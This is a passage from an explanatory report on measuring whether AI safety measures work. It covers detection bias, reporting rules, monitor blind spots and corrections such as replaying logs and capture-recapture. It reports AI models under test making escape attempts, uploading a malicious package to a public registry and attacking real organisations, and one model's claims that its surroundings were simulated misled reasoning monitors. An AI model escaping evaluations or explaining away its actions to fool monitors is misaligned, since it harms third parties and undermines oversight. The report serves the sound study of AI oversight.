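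*Baseline hospital performance and the impact of medical emergency teams* (Chen, Flabouris and colleagues, 2009) lists the results for each hospital. The combined rate fell in 6 of the 12 hospitals with a team and in 8 of the 11 controls. One control hospital went from 5.98 to 2.73 per 1,000 admissions. If it had bought a safety product that year, a before-and-after study would have shown a fall of more than half. The first measurement covered only two months, so some of these changes were probably due to chance.

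Staff had called the emergency team for only 30% of the patients who met the criteria for a call and later went to intensive care. The trial therefore tested a measure that hospitals were using only part of the time, and it doesn't prove that emergency teams are useless.

### When the control group changes too

Supporters of a measure can reply that a control group is useful only if it actually goes without the measure. Chen, Hemming and colleagues (2015), in *Secular trends and evaluation of complex interventions*, distinguish two ways controls improve, either of which can make a useful measure look ineffective. In contamination, controls learn about the measure from the participating sites and copy it. In the paper's "rising tide", the public concern that led to the study also leads everyone else to act.

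Timing helps to tell contamination from a rising tide. Contamination can begin only after the study has divided sites into groups, whereas a rising tide may start earlier and also reaches sites outside the study. Chen, Hemming and colleagues consider contamination very unlikely in the second phase of the Safer Patients Initiative, because researchers picked the control hospitals afterwards, so those hospitals couldn't have known they were controls. In the emergency team trial, control hospitals agreed not to publicise the study or change how their cardiac arrest teams worked. But *Introduction of Medical Emergency Teams in Australia and New Zealand* reports that 5 of the 11 control hospitals had introduced the new kind of team by 2005, so in a longer trial, more and more of the controls would have had the teams being tested.

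If a measure makes no difference while outcomes are already improving, it has added little to that improvement, which may be all a buyer needs to know. It could still work where nothing else is improving. A strong measure can also have a detectable effect on top of the existing trend. Chen, Hemming and colleagues cite a training programme for surgical teams that significantly reduced deaths even though annual mortality in the control group fell by 7%. They chose their main examples because the controls had improved, so we can't use those cases to estimate how often background change explains a success.

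Clean controls are likely to be even harder to find among AI developers, because safety practices can spread between them within weeks. In August 2026 Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to adopt the new rules. A testing company that works for several developers would probably use the safer set-up for all of them. If an evaluator used one of the other developers as a control, incidents might fall equally at both, and the rules would appear to have had no effect even though they had reduced incidents at both developers.

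## Do more recorded incidents mean more harm?

A before-and-after study can go wrong even if nothing else changes how many incidents occur. Recorded incidents are only the ones that someone or something noticed and logged, so their number also depends on how hard people are looking:

recorded incidents = exposure × incidents per unit of exposure × detection probability

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that raw counts from any source mix three factors: the incident rate, exposure and detection probability. Exposure is the amount of use in which an incident could occur, such as agent runs or miles driven, and the incident rate is the number of incidents per unit of exposure. Multiplying the two gives the number of incidents that occurred. Detection probability is the chance that an incident is recorded once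 it has occurred, so it affects only how many incidents people know about.

### The direction of the error

Suppose a company's agents do 50,000 runs a month and cause two incidents per 1,000 runs, or 100 a month. Staff notice 20% of them. The company then installs a monitor that lowers the incident rate to 1.2 per 1,000 and raises detection to 60%. Now suppose a different company, also with 100 incidents a month, starts to discipline teams whose agents cause incidents. The agents behave as before, but employees report 30% of incidents instead of 50%.

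| | Incidents that occur | Detection probability | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| New monitor | 100 → 60 | 20% → 60% | 20 → 36 |
| New disciplinary rule | 100 → 100 | 50% → 30% | 50 → 30 |

The monitor cut actual incidents by 40%, but recorded incidents rose by 80%. Recorded incidents fell by 40% under the disciplinary rule, even though it did not reduce actual incidents. An evaluator who saw only the recorded incidents would keep the rule and scrap the monitor.

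This error, called detection bias, makes the measure look worse than it was if detection improved between the two periods, and better if detection declined. So if recorded incidents fell even though detection improved, that is fairly strong evidence that actual incidents fell, as long as exposure didn't fall too. The actual fall was probably larger than the recorded one, but this doesn't show that the measure caused it.

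How much better detection can inflate an incident count depends on the share of incidents recorded at the start. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reach the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. Even perfect reporting could raise that count by only about 10%. If a company records 20% of its incidents, better detection alone could multiply its count by five. Even a modest improvement, from 20% to 33%, would hide a 40% fall in incidents.

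The formula leaves out false alarms, which add records when no incident occurred. It also uses a single detection rate for all incidents, although people usually notice some kinds much more readily than others.

The number of recorded incidents can depend heavily on how hard people look for them, as it does with blood clots in hospitals. *Evaluation of Surveillance Bias and the Validity of the Venous Thromboembolism Quality Measure* (Bilimoria and colleagues, 2013) covers clots after major surgery in nearly 2,800 American hospitals. The quarter of hospitals that scanned least did 32 scans and recorded 5.0 clots per 1,000 patients, while the quarter that scanned most did 167 scans and recorded 13.5 clots. Hospitals with more of the usual marks of quality gave preventive treatment slightly more often than those with fewer (95.5% of the time against 93.3%), yet they recorded more clots (6.4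 per 1,000 patients against 4.8).

A patient who chose a hospital for its low clot rate could easily end up in one that didn't look for clots. The study compares hospitals with each other rather than one hospital before and after a change. Some of the difference in clot rates may also be real, because doctors scan more when patients have worrying symptoms. But the rates are adjusted for patients' risk, and it's hard to believe that the better hospitals were causing more clots.

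### When the tool does the counting

A monitoring tool often produces the counts used to judge it, so introducing one usually changes the incident rate and the probability of detection at the same time. With most safety measures, an evaluator can hope that detection stayed the same, but a monitor is meant to change it.

For example, before August 2026, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but for most it only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. In August it added a live classifier, so an attempt that would probably have gone unnoticed in May would set off an alert in September.

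Blocking also makes it unclear what counts as an incident. Suppose models make 40 escape attempts in the spring, and 4 reach a real system. Staff eventually find those 4 but never learn of the other 36. In the autumn the models make another 40 attempts, and a new classifier blocks and logs 38. Incidents rose from 4 to 38 if the company counts log entries, but fell from 4 to 2 if it counts attempts that reached a real system. The second count is better here because it means the same thing in both periods, although the company still has to find the two attempts its classifier missed.

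Recorded incidents can fall without any fall in harm, because when a tool supplies the later count, the incidents it misses are left out. Suppose employees who read logs by hand catch 30 of 100 incidents, and the company replaces them with a monitor that catches 10 and prevents none. Recorded incidents fall by two thirds, and they would fall further if the monitor caught fewer. The same can happen if employees keep reading logs but do so less carefully because they trust the new tool. Recorded incidents may also fall at once when a company switches off a good monitor.

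A monitor also tends to miss particular kinds of incident. Anthropic tested its newer monitors on the three July incidents it had studied in depth. The live blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably. A set of monitors that read the models' reasoning after the fact caught two of the incidents but missed the one that worried Anthropic most, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry. The model had kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitors treated this as true and detected no real harm.

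Three incidents are far too few to estimate a detection probability, but they show that detection can fail for a reason connected to the danger. If later models get better at explaining away their actions, a monitor of this type will record fewer incidents as the models become more dangerous.

### Anthropic's search of its transcripts

Incidents can also go unrecorded for months, as those found in July show. Anthropic began reviewing its evaluation runs on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. It went through 141,006 runs in which Claude might have had internet access, and by the next day it had found three incidents. The earliest dated from April. In a letter, Rep. Casar's office in the US House of Representatives criticised the company for failing to detect it for about three months.

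Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations before it published its account, and neither had detected the intrusion. The software registry's security systems had removed the malicious package after about an hour, but nobody connected the package with an AI model under test. Without the search, the number of recorded incidents would probably still be zero.

Even Anthropic's search missed an incident. The company wanted to disclose quickly and used AI agents to pick out the relevant transcripts, but the agents overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. In August, while assembling material for METR, staff found a fourth incident in those runs, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and had gone unrecorded since January, about seven months.

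Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, selected 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. This is good evidence that the list of severe cases is close to complete, at least for cases that leave the traces the scan covered, but it is weaker evidence about milder cases.

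The same four incidents give opposite trends depending on which date an evaluator uses:

| Period in 2026 | By date of occurrence | By date of discovery |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | 1 | 0 |
| April to 22 July | 3 | 0 |
| 23 July to 31 August | 0 | 4 |

By date of discovery, Anthropic had no incidents until it started to tighten its safeguards, and then had four in six weeks. By date of occurrence, all four came before the tightening began. The date of occurrence is the right one to use, since a safeguard introduced in August can't affect an attack in January. But the lack of later incidents is weak evidence that the safeguards worked, because the period was short and Anthropic had paused its cybersecurity evaluations for part of it, which left fewer chances for an incident.

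Counting incidents by the date they occurred creates a further problem, because recent incidents have had less time to come to light. Suppose ten incidents occur every month and each takes three months to come to light. At the end of December, an evaluator compares January to June with July to December. All 60 incidents from the first half of the year are known, but only 30 from the second half are, those from July to September. Incidents seem to have halved, although the rate hasn't changed. If the evaluator waits until the end of March, all 60 incidents from the second half will be known too.

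When incidents take three to seven months to discover, a company that reports its results a few weeks after introducing a safeguard will nearly always look good. This effect should now be smaller for Anthropic, because live alerts have shortened the delay. A low count in autumn under the new monitoring would therefore be stronger evidence that few incidents occurred than the low count in spring, when hardly anyone was looking for them.

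The total also depends on what counts as one incident. The case involving Claude Opus 4.7 is one incident, but it consisted of four runs of the same evaluation that attacked the same company, so the four incidents involved seven runs. One could also count affected systems, and the malicious package ran on 15 real ones. All of these ways to count are reasonable, but switching from runs to incidents between two periods would cut the total from seven to four.

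### Who reports, and under what rule

Without monitoring, detection depends on people reporting incidents. Wei and Heim distinguish reporting systems meant for learning from those meant to hold someone accountable, and warn that the two aims conflict because people who fear a fine are less likely to report. A governance tool that penalises incidents can therefore reduce the number recorded without changing behaviour, as in the second row of the table above. A tool that promises not to punish honest reports can increase the number recorded in its first year, which makes a company look more dangerous.

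The number of recorded incidents also depends on who can report them. In the aviation example, reports came from at least ten systems besides the main one, and air traffic employees alone supplied 7% of the total. If an AI company opened a reporting form to customers as well as staff, its count would rise even if its models behaved the same as before.

Sometimes the reporting rule changes. Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles and driver-assistance systems. In June 2025 it relaxed the requirement. Companies no longer have to report an automated-vehicle crash that caused only property damage below a $1,000 threshold, or a driver-assistance crash solely because a vehicle needed towing.

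Suppose a robotaxi fleet has 100 crashes in the spring of 2025 and 100 in the autumn, and 25 in each season do only minor damage. If the new rule no longer requires reports of those minor crashes, reported crashes fall from 100 to 75. A company that had also released new driving software in June could credit the software with that 25% fall. The rule hardly affects reports of crashes that kill people or put them in hospital, so comparing only those would be much more reliable, but there are far fewer of them.

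AI developers can expect more changes of this kind. Mengesha and colleagues found that most AI deployments fall outside any reporting requirement, and that existing laws differ in which companies and harms they cover. New York's law will require a few more frontier developers to report incidents from 2027. Whenever a new reporting requirement starts, reports will rise above the number people volunteered before, and any safety measure introduced at about the same time will look less effective than it is.

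### What the public databases count

The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Until 2022, the annual total had stayed below 100. These totals aren't rates, so they can't show whether AI is becoming more dangerous, though people often read them as evidence that it is and may be right. Nobody has divided the totals by the amount of AI use, and for most kinds of AI this isn't possible.

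Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the number of Americans using a chatbot in a given week grew from about 34 million in January 2024 to about 243 million in December 2025. Compared with that sevenfold rise, 55% more incidents a year looks small. But chatbots account for only some of the incidents, and press interest in AI has also changed, so it would be just as wrong to conclude that AI has become safer.

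The AI Incident Database depends heavily on the press. No general law requires anyone to report AI incidents to it, so it collects those notorious enough for journalists or researchers to cover, and calls them "public incidents". Stanford HAI adds that human editors review each submission, that coverage leans towards English-language media and prominent cases, and that the totals for past years keep changing as editors add incidents. The database's *Apps and Summaries* page links to a chart of reporting lag, the gap between an incident and the first published report. As in Anthropic's case, the most recent year is always the least complete.

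The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that automatically gathers news reports in many languages. It counted 435 incidents in January 2026 alone, more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025. Both sources show a steep rise, but both depend on news coverage, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

Survey results, which don't depend on press coverage, are more mixed. Stanford HAI reports that the share of surveyed organisations with AI incidents was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. Among those with incidents, the share that had three to five rose from 30% to 50%. This could mean that these organisations had more incidents or that they got better at noticing them.

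Public databases are especially unsuited to judging a company's internal monitor. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* examines 480 incidents from the AI Incident Database and finds that internal monitoring had detected only 24 (5%). The paper suggests that incidents companies catch and resolve quietly seldom reach the database. A good internal monitor could therefore add incidents to the company's own count while keeping those same incidents out of the public one.

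### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues show how far apart different counts of the same problem can be. They looked for cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or suicide, or failed to discourage it, and compared 2024 with 2025:

| What they counted | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database: matching entries | 2 | 12 |
| AI Incident Database: instances of harm in those entries | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 |
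| OECD monitor: matching entries | 8 | 77 |
| OECD monitor: individual cases, without duplicates | 1 | 3 |
| Estimated US conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated US conversations with a harmful reply | 2.4 million | 4 million |

The jump from 2 to more than 10,000 came almost entirely from two entries, which covered whole populations of users or characters. One was based on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts. The other was an assessment, across several platforms, of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote self-harm and other dangers. The researchers used a language model to estimate how many instances of harm each entry contained. By contrast, the two entries from 2024 each described one person's suicide.

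The count rose several thousandfold mainly because OpenAI published a statistic and someone surveyed a group of platforms. OpenAI's figure doesn't measure harm by its chatbot, since a user can mention suicide and get a good answer. If the company had not published the figure, its record would look far better. The remaining entries from 2025 were six cases involving individual people, three reports of safety tests and a warning from the American Psychological Association. The number of cases involving individual people rose from two to six.

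To get closer to the real trend, Mengesha and colleagues estimated harm and exposure separately. They took OpenAI's figure that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and applied it to the estimated number of American chatbot users. They then used OpenAI's test results to estimate that the chatbot replied badly about 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

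On these estimates, relevant conversations tripled while the share with a harmful reply fell from 60% to about 33%, so the number of harmful replies rose by a factor of about 1.7. A public health official should care about that total, but someone evaluating OpenAI's model updates in 2025 should care about the share. Matching entries in the database rose sixfold, so an evaluator who relied on them would have wrongly concluded that the share had risen.

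These estimates are rough. They apply one company's figures to every chatbot, including companion apps that are popular with teenagers and may behave much worse. OpenAI's tests also used deliberately difficult conversations, so the totals of 2.4 and 4 million are probably too high. Mengesha and colleagues allowed for errors of up to a factor of two in the harm estimates and 1.5 in the exposure estimates. Their model then gave a weight of 59% to the conclusion that use was growing while harm per conversation fell, 10% to the conclusion that both were growing, and the rest to no clear answer.

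### The surge in software flaws

Better detection increased the number of recorded software flaws in 2026. Security organisations give each publicly known flaw a number in a shared catalogue. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the year's total passed 100,000 on 13 November, according to the security firm VulnCheck. A second count was 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws.

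The number of recorded software flaws can double in a year without software becoming twice as dangerous. Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026) reports that one July update to Google's Chrome browser fixed 433 flaws, compared with 11 in the equivalent update a year earlier. Google had found 401 of the 433 itself. Many were presumably in the code already, so fixing them made users safer even though the number of recorded flaws rose.

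Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) lists some more ordinary causes of the increase. Two organisations added old flaws to the CVE catalogue retrospectively, and there is more software than there used to be. The count often dips because the people who process reports are ill or on holiday. The catalogue also misses flaws in the small programs that AI assistants write for one-off use, and these may be a growing share of the real total.

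*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the number of recorded flaws rose by 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while the number of flaws that attackers exploited rose by only 10%. The ratio of exploited to recorded flaws fell to 1.4%, from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. Garrity also counted the flaws attackers exploited within 31 days of publication, which gives old and new flaws the same amount of time to be counted as exploited. There were about 200, much the same as in 2024 and 2025.

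By November the share had hardly moved, but VulnCheck had already added more flaws to its list of exploited ones than in all of 2025. Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026) puts the share at around 1.4% and reports 1,363 additions since January. That is 54% more than the 884 added in all of 2025 (VulnCheck, 2026), with six weeks of the year left. Garrity had counted 495 in the first six months, so nearly 870 came after June.

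A flaw gets on the list of exploited flaws only if someone detects the exploitation, so part of this increase may come from better tracking. Coverage also varies between lists. In the first half of the year, VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 of the exploited flaws against machines it keeps online as bait, and the US government's list included only 12 of those. Business Standard relied on the government's list when it reported in July that exploitation hadn't risen.

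The steady 1.4% is a poor guide to harm because AI-assisted searches inflate its denominator. A company can make the same mistake with its own monitor. Suppose it logs 100 incidents before installing the monitor, 10 of them serious, and 500 afterwards, 15 of them serious. The share of serious incidents falls from 10% to 3%, even though the number of recorded serious incidents rises by half.

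## How can detection be held constant or corrected for?

When a new monitor finds incidents that staff used to miss, a company can often correct the comparison by running the monitor over its old logs. In the earlier example, a monitor cut incidents from 100 a month to 60, but recorded incidents rose from 20 to 36. The monitor detects 60% of incidents, so it will find about 60 in the earlier month's logs. Recorded incidents then fall from 60 to 36, or 40%, which matches the actual fall even though the monitor misses two incidents in five.

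### Running the new detector over old logs

Comparing incident counts before and after a safety measure works only if the monitor misses the same share of incidents in both periods. If the company didn't start saving the model's reasoning until April, the monitor will find fewer incidents in March than in May, even if the model behaved the same in both months. The company also has to use the same version of the monitor, with the same threshold, on both sets of logs.

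Developers often build a monitor from incidents they already know about, so it is better at finding those than others. If they built it from the March incidents, it will catch a larger share of those than of the May incidents, and the fall in incidents will look too large. They can avoid this by developing the monitor on incidents from before March.

A monitor that blocks actions also makes the two periods differ, because it cuts the later runs short. The company should then count attempts in both periods, or first run the monitor in shadow mode, where it records verdicts without blocking anything.

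Companies can also replay known incidents through a new monitor. When Anthropic did this, it found that some of its monitors would have missed a case. A replay doesn't measure the detection probability for all incidents, because it includes only those that somebody had already found. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026) has this limitation. It tests AI code reviewers on 40 past code changes that introduced security flaws. Bug bounty participants, hired testers and the company's own engineers found the flaws, and each group tends to find certain types. A reviewer's score is therefore weak evidence of how well it detects the types that all three groups tend to miss.

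### Scoring both periods blind

People can rescore old records too, but they may expect the later ones to be better. *AI-Assisted Clinical Documentation in Routine Danish General Practice* deals with this by hiding from raters whether each clinical note came from before or after doctors started using an AI documentation tool. The researchers removed identifying details, shuffled the notes and had two outside doctors rate each one.

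Blinding fails if reviewers can tell from a record which period it comes from. In *Nurse-Led Ambient AI Scribe for Patient Safety Incident Investigation Reports (Project NARRATE)*, two reviewers scored 150 incident reports, but some of the later reports could have kept a recognisable structure from the AI tool. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with plain text. Agent logs contain many such clues, including model names, dates and any text that the safety measure adds. A reviewer of DunCrew's logs would recognise the later tasks from Governor's warnings. Evaluators can remove the clues they know about and then ask reviewers to guess the period of each log. If the guesses are no better than chance, the blinding probably worked.

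Rare incidents are a bigger problem because, at two per 1,000 runs, a random sample of 500 runs contains only one on average. Reviewers can read every run that the monitor flags and a random sample of the rest, but their estimate of how many incidents the monitor missed will still be imprecise. Suppose a month has 50,000 runs and 100 incidents, and the monitor flags 500 runs that include 60 of the incidents. Reviewers then read 1,000 of the 49,500 unflagged runs. Each incident they find there represents about 50, so their estimate of the total will be 60 if they find none, 110 if they find one and 159 if they find two.

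### Planting test incidents

Airports measure how well screeners detect threats by projecting images of bombs, guns and knives onto X-rays of real bags (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). Many countries require this, and airports use it to identify screeners who miss too many threats.

An AI company could plant simulated incidents among its agents' runs in the same way. If staff catch 10 of 50 planted incidents in March, their detection probability is about 20%, so 20 recorded incidents suggest that about 100 occurred. This estimate is rough, because catching 10 of 50 is compatible with a detection probability from 11% to 33%, or between 61 and 178 incidents. The company also has to start planting incidents before it introduces the monitor, because it can't find out in May what staff would have noticed in March.

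Planted incidents need to be about as hard to spot as real ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues point out that projected threats sometimes look unrealistic. Planted incidents also need to be rare if people do the checking. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews experiments in which people found a smaller share of targets when 2% of images contained one than when 50% did. If a company plants an incident in every tenth log, its reviewers will probably be more alert than usual, and the company will overestimate their detection probability.

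A dispute over ChatGPT's parental alerts shows how much test results can depend on the set-up. For Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*, testers created more than a dozen new teen accounts and linked each to a parent's account. They posed as teenagers in crisis and explicitly mentioned suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, in conversations that lasted from under five minutes to an hour. None of the linked parent accounts received an alert. Alerts arrived only for accounts that testers had used for weeks, so Common Sense Media concluded that the system responds to accumulated history rather than to the severity of a message.

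OpenAI replied that alerts don't work until the accounts have been linked for about three hours. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, a spokesperson says most of the testing may have finished before then. The accounts with weeks of history had also been linked for weeks, so either the history or the time since linking could explain the alerts that did arrive.

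Common Sense Media stands by its interpretation because some of the accounts that produced no alert had been linked for more than three hours. Those accounts are the relevant evidence. If there were six of them, the absence of alerts would still be compatible with a detection probability of up to 39%. Even 39% would be poor for a crisis alert, but the result wouldn't show that history triggers alerts. Waiting a day between linking the accounts and starting the conversations would have removed OpenAI's objection.

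### Estimating misses from two detectors

Capture-recapture estimates how many incidents went undetected without planting any. Ecologists developed it to count animals by catching some, marking and releasing them, and checking how many animals in the next catch were marked. For incidents, two detectors that work separately replace the two catches.

Suppose staff find 20 incidents in March, the monitor finds 60 when run over the same logs, and 12 incidents are on both lists. The monitor found 12 of the 20 that staff knew about, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all incidents, there were 60 / 0.6 = 100. With small numbers this simple version is slightly biased, so researchers usually use Chapman's formula, which *Hepatitis A surveillance* applies to two sources of case reports:

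total = (first list + 1) × (second list + 1) / (number on both + 1) − 1

| | Staff | Monitor | Both | Estimated total | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 20 | 60 | 12 | 98 | 69 to 126 |
| May | 12 | 36 | 7 | 59 | 38 to 81 |

The estimates are close to the true totals of 100 and 60, but the interval for the difference between them runs from about 3 to 74 incidents. A company with fewer incidents would learn very little.

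*What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) uses the method with two automated classifiers. One searched 2,000 prediction markets by keyword and flagged 49, while the other searched by meaning and flagged 56. The two lists shared 30 markets, which gives an estimated total of 91 (interval 78 to 104). Together the classifiers flagged 75, so they probably missed about 16.

That estimate is probably too low, because the method assumes the detectors are independent. Two detectors usually find the same obvious cases and miss the same subtle ones. Suppose 50 incidents are obvious and 50 are subtle, and each detector finds 80% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. Each detector finds 45 incidents, and about 32 or 33 are on both lists. The simple formula then gives a total of 62 instead of 100. Two monitors that read the same misleading chain of thought could easily have this problem.

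The problem is worse when one detector passes cases to the other. *Recapture or Precapture?* (Jones, Hickman and colleagues, 2014) shows that such referrals can seriously bias the result. If staff in the May example had also copied 20 of the monitor's other alerts into their own list, that list would have grown to 32 and the overlap to 27, and the estimate would have dropped from 59 to 43. A company should therefore record who found each incident first, and leave copied alerts out of the staff list.

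With only two lists, nobody can check from the lists themselves whether they are independent. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources for this reason, though it found only one study that had used three. An AI company could add customer complaints as a third source, provided customers don't hear about incidents from the company.

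### Correcting for misses and false alarms

Companies often use a language model as a judge to score large numbers of conversations. The judge misses some bad ones and flags some harmless ones. If people have labelled a sample, the evaluator can estimate both error rates and correct the result. Sensitivity is the share of bad conversations that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of harmless ones that it leaves alone. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain the standard correction, which dates from 1978:

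true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The numerator subtracts false alarms, and the denominator adjusts for the judge's overall accuracy. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the formula to GPT-5.4's judgements of whether pairs of items from different reviews were similar. In a labelled sample, GPT-5.4 correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar pairs (87.1%) and 91 of the 94 others (96.8%).

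Suppose a company's judge is equally accurate and flags 30% of conversations before a safety measure and 15% after. The corrected rates are 32% and 14%, so the fall is 56% rather than 50%. A judge's random errors generally make a real difference look smaller, as long as its error rates stay the same. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) also shows how to include uncertainty about the judge in the interval. For a weaker judge, with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, an interval narrower than ten percentage points can require about 200 labelled examples.

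An interval of ten points is useless when the true rate is 0.2%. At that rate, the GPT-5.4-like judge would flag 3.4% of conversations, and only about one flag in 20 would be correct. The corrected rate would then depend almost entirely on how many of the 94 harmless examples the judge happened to get right:

| Harmless examples judged correctly | Corrected rate (true rate 0.2%) |
|---|---|
| 90 of 94 | −1.1% |
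| 91 of 94 | 0.2% |
| 92 of 94 | 1.4% |

A difference of one example in either direction moves the estimate from an impossible negative rate to seven times the true rate. Estimating the rate to within 0.1 percentage points would require people to label about 170,000 harmless conversations.

The same thing happens in medicine, even when the measured rates are much higher. Edwards and colleagues correct the results of an HIV test that was positive for 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%. The corrected rate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points. The error is that large mainly because the study that checked the test's accuracy included only 32 people without HIV. Some researchers replace corrected rates below zero with zero, as in *Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests to achieve target specificity*. This avoids reporting an impossible rate but doesn't make the estimate more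 precise.

In a before-and-after study, most of the judge's false alarms cancel when the evaluator subtracts one period's flagged rate from the other's, provided the judge's specificity is almost exactly the same in both periods. If incidents fall from 2 to 1 per 1,000, the flagged rate falls by less than 0.1 percentage points, and a drop in specificity from 96.8% to 96.7% would hide the whole improvement. A new model's writing style could easily cause a change of that size. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing one set of labelled examples for several models assumes that the judge treats those models alike.

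For rare incidents, it is usually better to have people check every flag and count only the confirmed cases. False alarms then no longer matter much, and the evaluator only has to estimate the misses.

### OpenAI's update on sensitive conversations

OpenAI's evaluation of a ChatGPT update in October 2025 used several of these methods. The company had changed the default model on 3 October to respond better to users in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports three measures of the result:

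| Topic | Undesired responses in real use | Undesired responses, rated by clinicians | Compliance on hard test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | down 65% | down 39% (677 responses) | 27% → 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | down 65% | down 52% (630 responses) | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | down about 80% | down 42% (507 responses) | 50% → 97% |
| Compared with | August version of GPT-5 | GPT-4o, an older model | August version of GPT-5 |

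All three measures improved for all three topics, but the size of the improvement in one column can't be used to check the size in another. The clinicians' figures cover a longer period of development because their baseline is GPT-4o. Some of the improvement they found may have come with the first version of GPT-5, before the October update.

The figures from real use are the most relevant to users, but they depend most on detection. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that wrongly flagged one harmless message in 1,000 would produce at least ten false alarms for every real case. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and warns that small differences in measurement can have a large effect on its numbers. It also reports only percentage reductions, so a reader can't tell whether undesired responses fell from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%.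 For suicide and self-harm, the 65% reduction includes the effect of other safeguards that OpenAI introduced with the new model.

The test sets hold detection constant much better. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company created new tests for mental health and emotional reliance, then went back and ran them on the August model. Both models therefore took the same tests, and language models graded the answers.

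OpenAI built its two new tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, which lowers the old model's score. Failures fell by 90% and 95% on these tests, but by 47% and 44% on two older tests about self-harm. The new tests cover different topics, so selection may explain only part of this gap. OpenAI also uses the same written definitions of good and bad responses to train its models and to track their performance, so a high score could partly mean that the model has learned to satisfy those definitions.

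The clinicians provide a check from outside the automated system, although OpenAI doesn't report whether they knew which model wrote each response. They agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was undesirable. OpenAI calls this agreement fair, and it is modest given that two people guessing by coin toss would agree 50% of the time.

When clinicians disagree, the true improvement may be larger than the measured one. If each clinician misjudged 15% of responses at random, two of them would agree about 74% of the time. A true fall in undesired responses from 40% to 20% would then be measured as a fall from 43% to 29%, which is a reduction of a third instead of a half. The clinicians' lower percentages therefore aren't necessarily more realistic. Errors that favour one model, for example because clinicians like its tone, could bias the result in either direction.

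Independent tests support the direction of the change. In August 2026, the AI research lab Transluce reported results from pairing 157 simulated users with 77 model variants released over about two years. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o and two other older models. Transluce could access the older models only through the developer interface, so it couldn't test them with the safeguards most users would have had.

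### Keeping later results comparable

OpenAI warned in October 2025 that its future measurements might not be directly comparable with past ones, and its later reports have proved hard to compare. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a 50% improvement in safe responses to suicide and self-harm cases in long conversations. That figure measures safe responses, whereas the earlier headline figure measured undesired ones, and it comes from different tests. In September 2026 the company introduced another benchmark, developed with more than 80 licensed experts. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports another comparison, in which newer models followed safety policies in about 99% of responses in simulated conversations about self-harm, against 86% for an earlier model. These figures can't be combined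 with the 91% from October 2025 to show a trend.

To hold detection constant, a company that introduces a better test can still run the old one, with the old grader, on each new model. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026) calls for reproducible analyses with version numbers for this reason.

Common Sense Media used the same prompts to test ChatGPT before and after the launch of the teen version in August 2026. Psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the prompts called for a crisis resource. Among responses to these prompts, the share naming a crisis hotline fell from 33% to 23%, while the share encouraging the teenager to talk to a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. Because the prompts were the same, a change in what users asked can't explain either result. But the underlying model may also have changed, and Common Sense Media acknowledges that it can't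 separate this from the effect of the teen version.

### Outcomes recorded without the tool

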